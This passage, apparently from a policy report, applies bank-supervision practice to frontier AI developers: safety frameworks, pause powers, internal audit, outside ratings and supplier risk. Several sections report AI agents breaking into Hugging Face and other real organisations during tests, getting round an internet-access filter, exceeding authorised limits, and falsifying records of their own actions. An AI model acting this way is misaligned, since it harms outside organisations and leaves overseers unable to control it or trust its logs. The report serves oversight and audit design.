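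Since 2016, British banks have had to tell their regulators in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. Campos and colleagues propose something similar for AI developers. Each risk would have a named owner, the board would oversee senior managers' decisions about risk, and an independent audit function would be free to challenge them. With a named owner, executives cannot each assume that someone else is dealing with a problem. But the owner has a reason to play the problem down, so a supervisor should not rely on that person's account alone.

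A record with no objections from safety staff can mislead, because the staff may have given up after always losing. Suppose safety staff at one developer object to twenty launches and management overrules them twice, while staff at another developer never object. A supervisor would need to read the two overruled objections at the first developer and interview employees at the second, without letting the company choose them.

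Banks try to make senior staff more careful by deferring part of their bonuses and reclaiming the money if things go wrong. This would probably work less well at an AI developer. Suppose a launch would add $10 million to the value of an executive's shares but carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out $60 million of them. The executive's expected loss is only $0.6 million, so the executive still gains by launching, even if the disaster would do $60 billion of damage to the public. Deferral is still worth having, but it matters more that nobody's bonus depends on a launch date and that product managers do not set the pay of the people who check their work.

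The *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides some public evidence on culture. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and grades nine companies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Policies scored best on explaining how to raise a concern and worst on explaining how the company would investigate it, where even the highest-scoring companies got zero or close to it. Reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not treated whistleblowers as their policies or stated procedures promised. They disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where nobody had reported retaliation but there was little evidence either way. A supervisor could gather more by interviewing staff.

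### Safety frameworks as risk limits

A bank's board sets written limits on the risk it will accept. It might decide that a trading desk may not risk losing more than £50 million in a day. A desk that reaches the limit has to reduce its positions whatever the traders think of the market, and only someone senior outside the desk can raise the limit.

A developer's nearest equivalent is its safety framework, the published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Like a trading limit, a framework is supposed to settle the company's response before anyone has a launch to defend.

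If a bank's board loosens a limit, the bank must still meet regulators' capital requirements, but a developer that loosens its framework usually has no comparable minimum to meet. Developers' limits are also vaguer. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that companies rarely give thresholds as numbers, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a developer has reached one.

#### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

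In earlier versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for what its models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it made the change to avoid slowing development.

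The case for this condition is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take over its work. Suppose a year of work carries a 1% risk of disaster at the careful developer and 3% at a rival. Stopping removes the 1%, but if half of the work then moves to the rival, that adds 1.5%, so the total risk rises. Stopping reduces the total only if less than a third of the work moves.

The argument is weakest in the situation Anthropic wrote the pledge for. The pledge applied only when the company's own safeguards were inadequate, and at that point its risk might well be 3% too. Stopping would then reduce the total risk unless all the work moved to the rival. Anthropic would also judge whether its own lead was significant, when it had a strong commercial reason to find that it was not.

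Critics were mostly worried about the effect on other companies. One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, and one reviewer noted that developers generally no longer require strict application of their rules when competitors do not follow similar ones. If each company waits for the others to stop, none will. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint pause, but only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. Neither has defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when to end it.

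Bank boards raise their limits too, and supervisors don't automatically object. It matters whether the board raised the limit because the bank had become better at managing the risk or because the bank was about to reach the limit. Competition is a poor reason by this standard. In 2007 Citigroup's chief executive said that as long as the music was playing, his bank had to keep dancing. The bank needed a government rescue the following year.

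In Anthropic's favour, the new policy provides for regular risk reports with outside review and for outside checks on whether the company has followed its own procedures. The index's reviewers still thought it the most detailed framework in the industry. The policy may also be more honest. A supervisor is better off knowing there is no firm limit than relying on a strict pledge that the company would have abandoned under pressure. A fair rating would therefore credit Anthropic for reporting risk and mark it down for lacking a firm limit, without averaging the two.

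### The power to stop

A limit means little unless someone can enforce it even when doing so is expensive. OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported on 18 August that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

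A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, traced it to an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training got round a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

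Both training pauses came late, after agents had already got out, and the first came after damage to another company. OpenAI took 23 days from the monitoring alert in June to link the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. In September it took at most five days from the incident to begin a much wider pause. This looks like an improvement, though one incident was much harder to recognise than the other, and there are only two cases.

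The shelved release is better evidence of a working control, because the company gave up a planned launch after tests found a fault and before any customer had the model. But the decision protected only the public. OpenAI's staff had to run GPT-6.1 Astra to test it, and the July incident showed that a model that exceeds its authority is also dangerous inside the company.

These decisions show that OpenAI's leaders were willing to stop, but not whether anyone could have stopped the work against their wishes. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews whether safeguards are sufficient. The index's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. They found that Meta's framework gave its board no power over release decisions, and that xAI had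 not defined who makes them.

A supervisor would therefore look for a costly decision to halt an activity that the chief executive did not want halted, and check whether the decision held. If there has never been one, the supervisor could run a drill. An inspector might ask a night-shift engineer what would happen if an agent escaped now, whom they would call, and whether they could shut down the run without permission. At OpenAI, a drill would show whether the promised clarification of who may pause an activity had reached staff.

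Decisions to restart deserve as much attention as decisions to stop. Only a day after OpenAI's restart in July, agents reached the internet again. In September the company said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. A supervisor would want to see the evidence for that confidence and find out whether anybody disagreed.

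### Outside ratings of developers

No supervisor rates AI developers in this way yet, but private organisations publish ratings of their own. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades in each area, and averaged the areas to get an overall score between 0 (an F) and 4.3 (an A+). These are the overall results, with three of the six areas:

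| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C- | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F |
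| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Under OSFI's weakest-link rule, the grade for existential safety would lower Anthropic and OpenAI to a D+ and Google DeepMind to a D, and the other six companies would fail. Averaging the grades lets good transparency make up for the lack of a credible plan to control such systems.

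The governance grade is also narrower than its name suggests. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth is whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. The institute grades risk ownership and oversight in a separate category, safety frameworks. Anthropic's B therefore provides little information about what its directors know or how it pays its executives.

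SaferAI rates developers separately, and in its 2025 round no company did better than "weak": Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so these figures are a better guide to how strictly it marks than to where the companies now stand. The two ratings overlap because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers use SaferAI's indicators and evidence when they grade safety frameworks.

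Both ratings mainly measure control risk. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* reproduces a passage in which SaferAI describes its subject as companies' "risk management practices". In the index, testing, frameworks, governance and openness are all controls or evidence about them. Only the "current harms" area contains much business risk, since it includes how models behave in safety tests and whether the company sells to armed forces. Neither organisation scores how capable a company's models are. The index uses capability mainly to choose which companies to grade, so it does not rank them by danger, and Anthropic can come first while building some of the most dangerous models in the industry.

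A newer tracker comes closer to business risk by comparing how models behave as autonomous agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences, with models whose weights are public doing worst. Mistral, which publishes its models, told AFP that the index did not suit its way of developing AI (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). The company has a point about some indicators, such as those that reward a developer for publishing its chatbot's standing instructions. But open release does not explain why Mistral has no safety framework. If anything, it makes one more necessary, because a developer cannot take back a model that others have downloaded.

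The index relies on what companies choose to disclose, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also pointed out. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims or assess how well they protect model weights, and that it may undervalue safety culture. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The institute's own views also affect the scores, because one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

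Even so, before the Hugging Face incident, the reviewers had found an important weakness at OpenAI. They noted that outside testers had finished their work only after broad use within the company, and the institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before that use began. A supervisor could have followed up by asking for the monitoring records, which the reviewers had no power to do. The same index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment.

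Bank supervisors share a firm's overall rating with its chief executive or board and forbid the firm to publish it, as Black found in all three countries she studied. Public grades put pressure on companies that nobody supervises, but they also give companies a reason to improve whatever outsiders can see.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, though Trump called it "morally binding". Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

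1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that problems are fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

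A bank supervisor would recognise this structure, including the auditors' direct line to the board. It is also more than some signatories had before, given what the index's reviewers found at Meta and xAI. But the auditors' task is narrow. They assess whether controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, and a control can operate as intended but still be too weak. In June 2026 OpenAI's monitoring of its coding models might have passed such an audit while its hacking tests went largely unmonitored. OSFI's test, whether controls are enough for the particular business, is harder to pass.

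The accord also sets no limit on acceptable risk. The board committee must see that the company fixes problems, but the text does not give the committee the power to veto releases or halt training. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or testing method, although the companies said they would meet regularly to agree on standards. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and decide what the auditor examines.

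The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. The first moves after the signing were mostly administrative. An executive order issued that day required agencies to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators partly provide the third layer, though OpenAI had already promised, before the accord, to bring them in. For the fourth layer, a supervisor would start by reading the minutes of each new board committee to find the first time the committee sent something back.

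## Internal audit and how far a supervisor can rely on it

Under the White House accord, each company agreed to have an internal team that checks whether its controls work. Banks have long had such a team, called internal audit, which tests the bank's governance, risk management and controls. It is independent of management and reports to the board. Supervisors rate internal audit as one of the bank's controls, but they also use it as a source of information and do less checking of their own where the auditors are good. An agency with few AI experts would want to do the same at a developer. Whether it could do so safely depends on whether developers have such auditors, what those auditors have access to, and how much harm a mistake would do.

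### The three lines model

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk in three. The first line does the risky work and manages its dangers, the second line advises and challenges the first, and the third line, internal audit, checks both and tells the board what it finds. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, applied this model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). He writes that its origins are unclear but that it spread after the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation used the model, rising to 96% among financial institutions.

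| Line | Job | Teams at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | Does the work and manages its risks | Research leads, product managers and engineers, up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer |
| **Second** | Supports, monitors and challenges the first line | Risk management, legal and compliance |
| **Third** | Checks the other two and reports to the board | Internal audit |

Safety teams are hard to assign to a line. Schuett notes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could do second-line work but rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and he advises against giving them the job. A team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is building part of the product, so it seems to belong in the first line whatever it is called. Some senior posts are also hard to assign. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions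 and also oversees the company's safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) could not tell whether the post belonged to the first or second line. A supervisor could settle such cases by asking whether the person would ever have to check their own decision.

The same question applies to the accord's internal teams, which must also make sure that problems are fixed. Auditors can follow up on fixes, but if they design them, they will later be auditing their own work.

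Critics in finance have found several faults in the model. Risk-takers often earn more by taking risks, and their overseers may be too close to them or lack the expertise to object. The overseers may also see only what the first line chooses to show them, and with so many people watching, each may leave the problem to someone else.

There is little evidence on whether the three lines of defense model reduces risk, and Schuett found no high-quality studies of the question. The evidence for internal audit on its own is somewhat better, but some of it comes from surveys of perceptions. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The audits may have made those units safer, or they may only have reassured the managers.

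### Schuett's argument for internal audit

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, makes the case for auditors in particular. Together with a point from his earlier paper about outside auditors, his argument has five premises:

1. Some of a developer's methods for managing risk are probably flawed, because the dangers are new, there is little historical data, and the field has few settled practices.
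2. The people who use those methods are badly placed to find the flaws. Those who build a model often test it as well, and a pause is so expensive that staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.
3. The board is responsible for overseeing risk and can replace executives, but its outside directors work part-time and depend on those same executives for information.
4. Internal auditors can look for flaws and report them to the board without going through management. A chief risk officer tells the board how much risk there is, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that report.
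5. Outside auditors cannot fully replace them, because outsiders may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive material from them, and their audits usually cover a single moment.

The premises about hidden flaws look stronger since the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI's hacking tests were largely unmonitored. An auditor can fairly easily spot a gap in monitoring like this, even though the people involved can easily overlook it.

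Schuett supports the premise about boards with the example of OpenAI in 2023, when directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and reportedly believed that he had withheld important information. Altman returned and several directors left. Schuett admits that nobody can tell what an internal audit function would have changed.

The fourth premise is the weakest, and he concedes two limits that bear on it. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. The benefits also depend on able individuals, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. He suggests that developers hire both auditors and AI governance experts and train each group in the other's field. When he wrote, no established method existed for auditing a frontier developer.

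The remaining limit is that internal audit can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of OpenAI's methods, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that this delay would be good for society and perhaps for the company, since rushed releases can be expensive. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

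Schuett concludes that none of these limits outweighs the benefits. He seems right that a developer is better off with internal auditors than without them. For a supervisor, though, capture is a much more serious problem than friction. If management controls the auditors, a supervisor that relies on them is relying on management while believing it has an independent opinion.

He also suggests that auditors could receive whistleblower complaints, because auditors are independent of management but can still handle secret information. This isn't typical for internal audit, but it could help at companies where staff do not trust the existing channels.

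### Which developers have internal auditors for safety

No frontier developer is publicly known to have an internal audit function that tests whether its controls against catastrophic risk work. Schuett found no sign of any internal audit function at the leading developers, but he relied on public information, and companies may call the function something else.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI later scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria, including internal audit. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, at 50%, because its framework is subject to the company's "independent internal audit". It was unclear whether those auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff follow procedures. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati AI company, each scored 25%. Google DeepMind and xAI each scored 10%, and the other seven, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero.

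These scores measure written commitments, so a company could have auditors that its framework does not mention. Large technology companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft have ordinary internal audit departments, but Schuett observed in 2022 that these departments often neglect AI's risks to society. Anthropic has a team that works to demonstrate how its alignment methods could fail. This is useful work for an auditor, but the team would count as internal audit only if it were independent of management and reported directly to the board.

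None of the six companies that signed the White House accord scored above 25%. If they keep their promise, most will be building something their safety frameworks barely mentioned.

### What the auditors would examine

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) work through the practical choices. They divide audits into three levels:

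| Level | What auditors test | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Whether tests reveal dangerous abilities and filters block harmful requests | Fast | High |
| **System** | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice | Moderately fast | Medium |
| **Governance** | Who makes decisions, who can object, and whether warnings reach the board | Slowly | Low |

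Model audits examine the source of the danger most directly, but their findings soon go out of date because people keep discovering new ways to get past safeguards. They also don't protect against model theft. Governance audits cost less and their findings stay current longer, but they can miss technical failures. For example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, but had not fixed a known software flaw. System audits can show whether staff would detect and contain a problem, but not how often the model would cause one. According to the paper, audits covering all three levels are the most robust, because a failure at one level may show up at another, but they also cost the most.

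Gomez and colleagues expect system findings to last fairly well because companies change their infrastructure deliberately, whereas attackers constantly put pressure on a model's safeguards. The Hugging Face incident casts doubt on this, because OpenAI's own agents put pressure on its infrastructure from inside. An audit of containment, like the supervisor's control rating, should therefore lapse when a more capable model arrives.

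### Staffing, timing and access

A developer can employ its own internal auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. Its own auditors know the company and can examine secrets without those secrets leaving it. However, outsiders may doubt their impartiality, and an auditor who came from a safety team may have designed the controls under review. An outside firm can start quickly and brings experience from other industries, but it has to receive sensitive information and may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice. The British bank Monzo fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later combined outside and in-house auditors, and by 2024 had brought most of the work in-house.

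Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. The head can keep the most sensitive material inside the company and let the specialists see less. The paper gives the example of METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect the sensitive evidence behind those answers. This protects secrets, but a supervisor should give such a review less weight than one in which the reviewers saw the evidence.

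#### How often to audit

Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. That may be often enough for auditing governance, but AI risks can change much faster. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyber attacks in which people still closely directed its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Professional guidance recommends reviewing the risk assessment behind an audit plan at least quarterly. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing the fastest-changing areas more often after a serious incident or an unexpected gain in capability.

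Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. If auditors had started one at OpenAI on 26 May 2026, around the time an internal team first noticed signs of trouble, they would have finished between 7 and 21 July. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, so the review could easily have come too late. Auditors would have been more useful months earlier, when they could have listed everywhere that OpenAI ran its models and asked which of those places nobody was monitoring.

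Automated auditing could run continuously and spare staff many requests for documents. It suits logs and access controls best. But somebody has to audit the tools, especially if they are AI models.

#### What the auditors can see

Auditors can vouch only for what they have examined. Organisation charts and board minutes show how a company intends to manage risk, and written procedures show whether a control is well designed. To learn whether the control works, auditors need interviews and incident records, and often logs, test results or direct access to a model. Boeing had documented procedures for building the 737 MAX, but audits of actual practice found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

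The most informative evidence is also the most dangerous to leak. A company can reduce the risk of a leak by having auditors work in secure rooms, recording their sessions, and limiting how long they have access and how much they can see. OpenAI let Apollo Research examine the reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models under such limits. If a company still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues say auditors should state explicitly that they can offer only limited assurance. A supervisor should look for that statement before reading the conclusions.

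### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The European Union has a code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code's commitment 8 requires signatories to define and document who is responsible for assessing how they identify, reduce and monitor systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most capable models). The assessment results must go to the board or an equivalent body.

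The commitment lets companies decide who carries out the assessment. Using internal audit would be a natural way to comply, but a company could apparently give the task to someone who reports to the chief executive on everything else. A supervisor would need to find out who had the job and whether that person could criticise senior managers without risking their own career.

### Outside evaluations and independent audits

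"Audit" can refer to several kinds of work, which answer different questions:

| Work | Question | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal audit** | Do the company's own processes and controls work? | The board |
| **Outside model evaluation** | What can this model do, and how does it behave? | The developer, and the public if the results come out |
| **Independent audit** | Are the company's claims true, and does it meet the relevant standards? | Regulators, customers and the public |

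METR, for example, regards itself as a research organisation, not an auditor. An evaluation could measure a model's hacking ability very accurately without showing whether the developer's night shift would respond to an alert. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes much broader independent audits, in which private auditors would use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against standards.

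#### Illinois

Illinois enacted a law on 6 July 2026 that requires large AI developers to have an independent audit every year. California and New York have similar transparency laws but do not require an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois law covers every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million need an audit. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets both conditions if that is later.

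The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids a fee that depends on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, but may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The auditor reports on compliance and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority.

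This audit could be valuable evidence for a supervisor, but it has weaknesses. Much of the auditor's work is checking whether the developer has followed its own published framework. The framework must cover certain subjects, including the risks of internal use, but the developer sets its own thresholds, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer large enough to need an audit, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

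State officials may not see the full report, though a bank supervisor would expect to. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. They can ask for access to the report, but the law still lets the developer redact things like trade secrets and security details.

#### California

In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills on outside checks of AI. CIO Dive reports that one, SB 813, sets out how independent organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law. The other, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

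The registry regulates auditors but does not require developers to hire them. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025), analyzing an earlier version of the bill, wrote that it would set minimum standards for AI audits carried out under any state statute. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-written summary of the bill as it stood in March 2026, also describes a ban on conflicts of interest and a process for reporting misconduct. Such a registry could make it easier to exclude bad auditors, but it would not show that a registered auditor could find a flaw in a developer's containment.

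### When reliance is safe

In finance, reliance means that a supervisor uses the auditors' work in place of some of its own, as OSFI did under its 1999 framework. If a bank's internal auditors have tested its loan files thoroughly, the supervisor can read their working papers, check a small sample and use the time saved for other work. It has to look at many more files if the auditors are weak, so the bank has a reason to pay for good ones. Schuett notes that auditors' own professional standards similarly require the head of audit to consider relying on other people's checks, partly to avoid duplicating work.

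Sampling works well for loan files because there are many of them and one bad loan does little harm. Suppose a developer's auditors have approved thousands of records of agents' internet access, and the supervisor checks 60 at random. If the auditors wrongly approved 5% of the records, the supervisor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If they wrongly approved only one in a thousand, the supervisor has about a 94% chance of finding none. A small sample can therefore reveal careless auditors, but it will probably miss a rare failure. If a single failure could release a dangerous model, the supervisor needs to test the control directly.

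Reliance is also risky if the auditors use the same evidence as the people they are checking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer's monitoring has a serious gap. If independent auditors would find 80% of such gaps, a clean report lowers the chance to about 2%. If they work from the same incomplete logs as the monitoring team and would find only 20% of gaps, a clean report lowers it only to about 8%, though the two reports might look identical. METR's finding that agents had falsified some records of their own actions makes this a practical concern, even though OpenAI says its monitors' logs were unaffected.

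Before relying on a developer's auditors, a supervisor would want to know who can appoint or dismiss the head of audit and who sets their pay, because an auditor may be slow to criticise a chief executive who can dismiss them. The supervisor should also test the auditors' skill. It could check whether they had warned of the weaknesses behind recent incidents, or have someone plant a harmless fault in a monitoring system to see whether they find it. From 2028 the Illinois audits could provide another check. If the independent auditor found a serious problem that the internal auditors had missed, the supervisor would have a reason to trust the internal auditors less.

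Even very good auditors would deserve more trust in some areas than in others. This is one way to divide the work:

| Area | Reliance on good internal auditors | What the supervisor should do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Routine procedures, such as staff training and access approvals | High | Check a small random sample |
| Logging and monitoring | Moderate | Compare the logs with a separate record, and stage a harmless incident to see who responds |
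| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Low | Have a different evaluator repeat the most important ones |
| Containment and security of model weights | Low | Commission its own attempts to break out and break in |
| Senior managers' power to overrule safety staff | None | Read the minutes and interview the people who were overruled |

Reliance decreases down the table partly because the possible harm grows, and a developer has nothing like bank capital to absorb it if the supervisor trusts a bad audit. The last row, however, is last because senior managers are the people most able to pressure auditors.

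The more dangerous a developer's models become, the less a supervisor should rely on the developer's internal auditors to check the most important controls. Developers would then have less incentive than banks to maintain good internal audit, since a developer with excellent auditors might still face close inspection. The supervisor could preserve some of that incentive by doing fewer routine checks on developers with good auditors, since these checks take up a lot of a developer's time but rarely concern the worst dangers.

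A supervisor starting now could rely little on internal audit, because no developer has documented having auditors who meet these conditions. It would have to test the most important controls itself or make the developer pay someone else to test them.

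## Outsourcing and dependence on other firms

AI developers rent computers from other companies, sell model access through them, and pay them to test whether the models are dangerous. Banks have depended on suppliers for much longer, and their supervisors let them outsource work but still hold them responsible for it. If a contractor loses customers' records, the supervisor treats the loss as the bank's failure, regardless of who has to pay under the contract.

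### How supervisors enforce the rule

The Basel Committee (2025) issued principles for managing third-party risk because banks increasingly rely on suppliers for services they had not previously performed themselves. The twelve principles cover the relationship with a supplier from the first risk assessment to the end of the contract, according to ORX's *BCBS third-party risk principles*. They replace guidance from 2005 that dealt only with outsourcing. Digital Watch's *Basel Committee of banking regulators proposes principles to reduce risk* reported that, under the 2024 draft, a bank's board would have ultimate responsibility for outsourced services and banks would have to document their plans for outages.

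The broader scope would suit AI developers, because a developer that buys chips depends on the seller even though it is not outsourcing anything it used to do.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, turns the rule into specific duties for financial firms that use technology suppliers. A supervisor of AI developers could adapt them to outside evaluators, the companies that test developers' models:

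| Tool | What a bank must do under DORA | Equivalent for a developer that uses an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| **Register** | List its contracts with technology suppliers and make the list available to its supervisor | List who tests which models, where, and with which safeguards switched off |
| **Audit rights** | Secure the right, for itself and its supervisor, to inspect suppliers of critical services | Inspect the test environment and try to get out of it before a model goes in |
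| **Exit plan** | Work out how to leave a supplier without disrupting critical services | Have another evaluator ready, or accept a delay to the launch |
| **Concentration check** | Consider before signing whether the supplier would be hard to replace | Find out how many other developers use the same evaluator |

A bank can examine its own dependence on a supplier but cannot easily see how much other banks depend on it. *Sound management of third-party risk*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, points out that concentration can also build up across the financial sector. If forty banks each run a tenth of their systems with the same cloud company, none of them looks especially dependent, but a failure at that company would disrupt all forty.

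Supervisors therefore oversee some suppliers directly. The European authorities had designated 19 suppliers as critical under DORA by July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. That month the UK Treasury designated its first four "critical third parties", which belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. British regulators can now demand information from these companies, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) says that banks must still do their own supplier checks and contingency planning.

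### Controls, inputs and distribution

A developer can outsource a control, buy an input, or let another company distribute its models. These affect its two ratings differently.

Outsourcing a control, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or red-teaming, mainly raises control risk. The evaluator may miss something, and a developer that stops doing this work itself may lose the skill to notice. A hacking test is also dangerous in itself, because the developer puts a capable model, often with its safeguards off, into another company's network. A supervisor should therefore record the test under business risk too.

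Frontier AI developers rely on other firms for cloud computing, chips, and the work of people who write training examples or grade a model's answers. Poor or tampered training data can give a model bad tendencies, which is a business risk, and the developer's checks on that data are a control. A cloud company that stores model weights handles part of the developer's security, so weaknesses in that company's security raise the developer's control risk.

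Running short of chips or computing power is mostly a commercial problem. It could even make a developer less dangerous for a time, since it could not run as many models. In banking, by contrast, the loss of a major supplier usually hurts the public as well as the bank. The supervisor would look at how the developer rations its remaining computing power. If the developer cuts the share for monitoring before the share for research, control risk rises while the company is under pressure.

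Distributing a model through other firms mainly raises business risk. Cloud companies resell access and other businesses build products on the model, so more people can use it and connect it to more tools. Distribution can also raise control risk, because the developer may see less of what those users do. Suppose a developer detects 90% of serious misuse by its direct customers but none through resellers, which account for 40% of use. If misuse is spread evenly, the developer detects 54% of it overall, and less if the worst users deliberately choose resellers. The supervisor would want to know who monitors the resellers' customers and how quickly a customer's access could be cut off.

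### The tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during tests involving the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023, tests models for the largest developers before release. It has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*. The attack on Hugging Face was separate and came from tests that OpenAI ran itself.

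In Irregular's exercises, the model's task was to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models were told they had no internet access when they did. In one scenario, the fictional company had the same name as a real website.

#### What each developer disclosed

Anthropic began a review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found six runs, the earliest from April, in which three models got into the systems of three organisations. One model accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data, and another published software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of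 the report, and neither had noticed anything.

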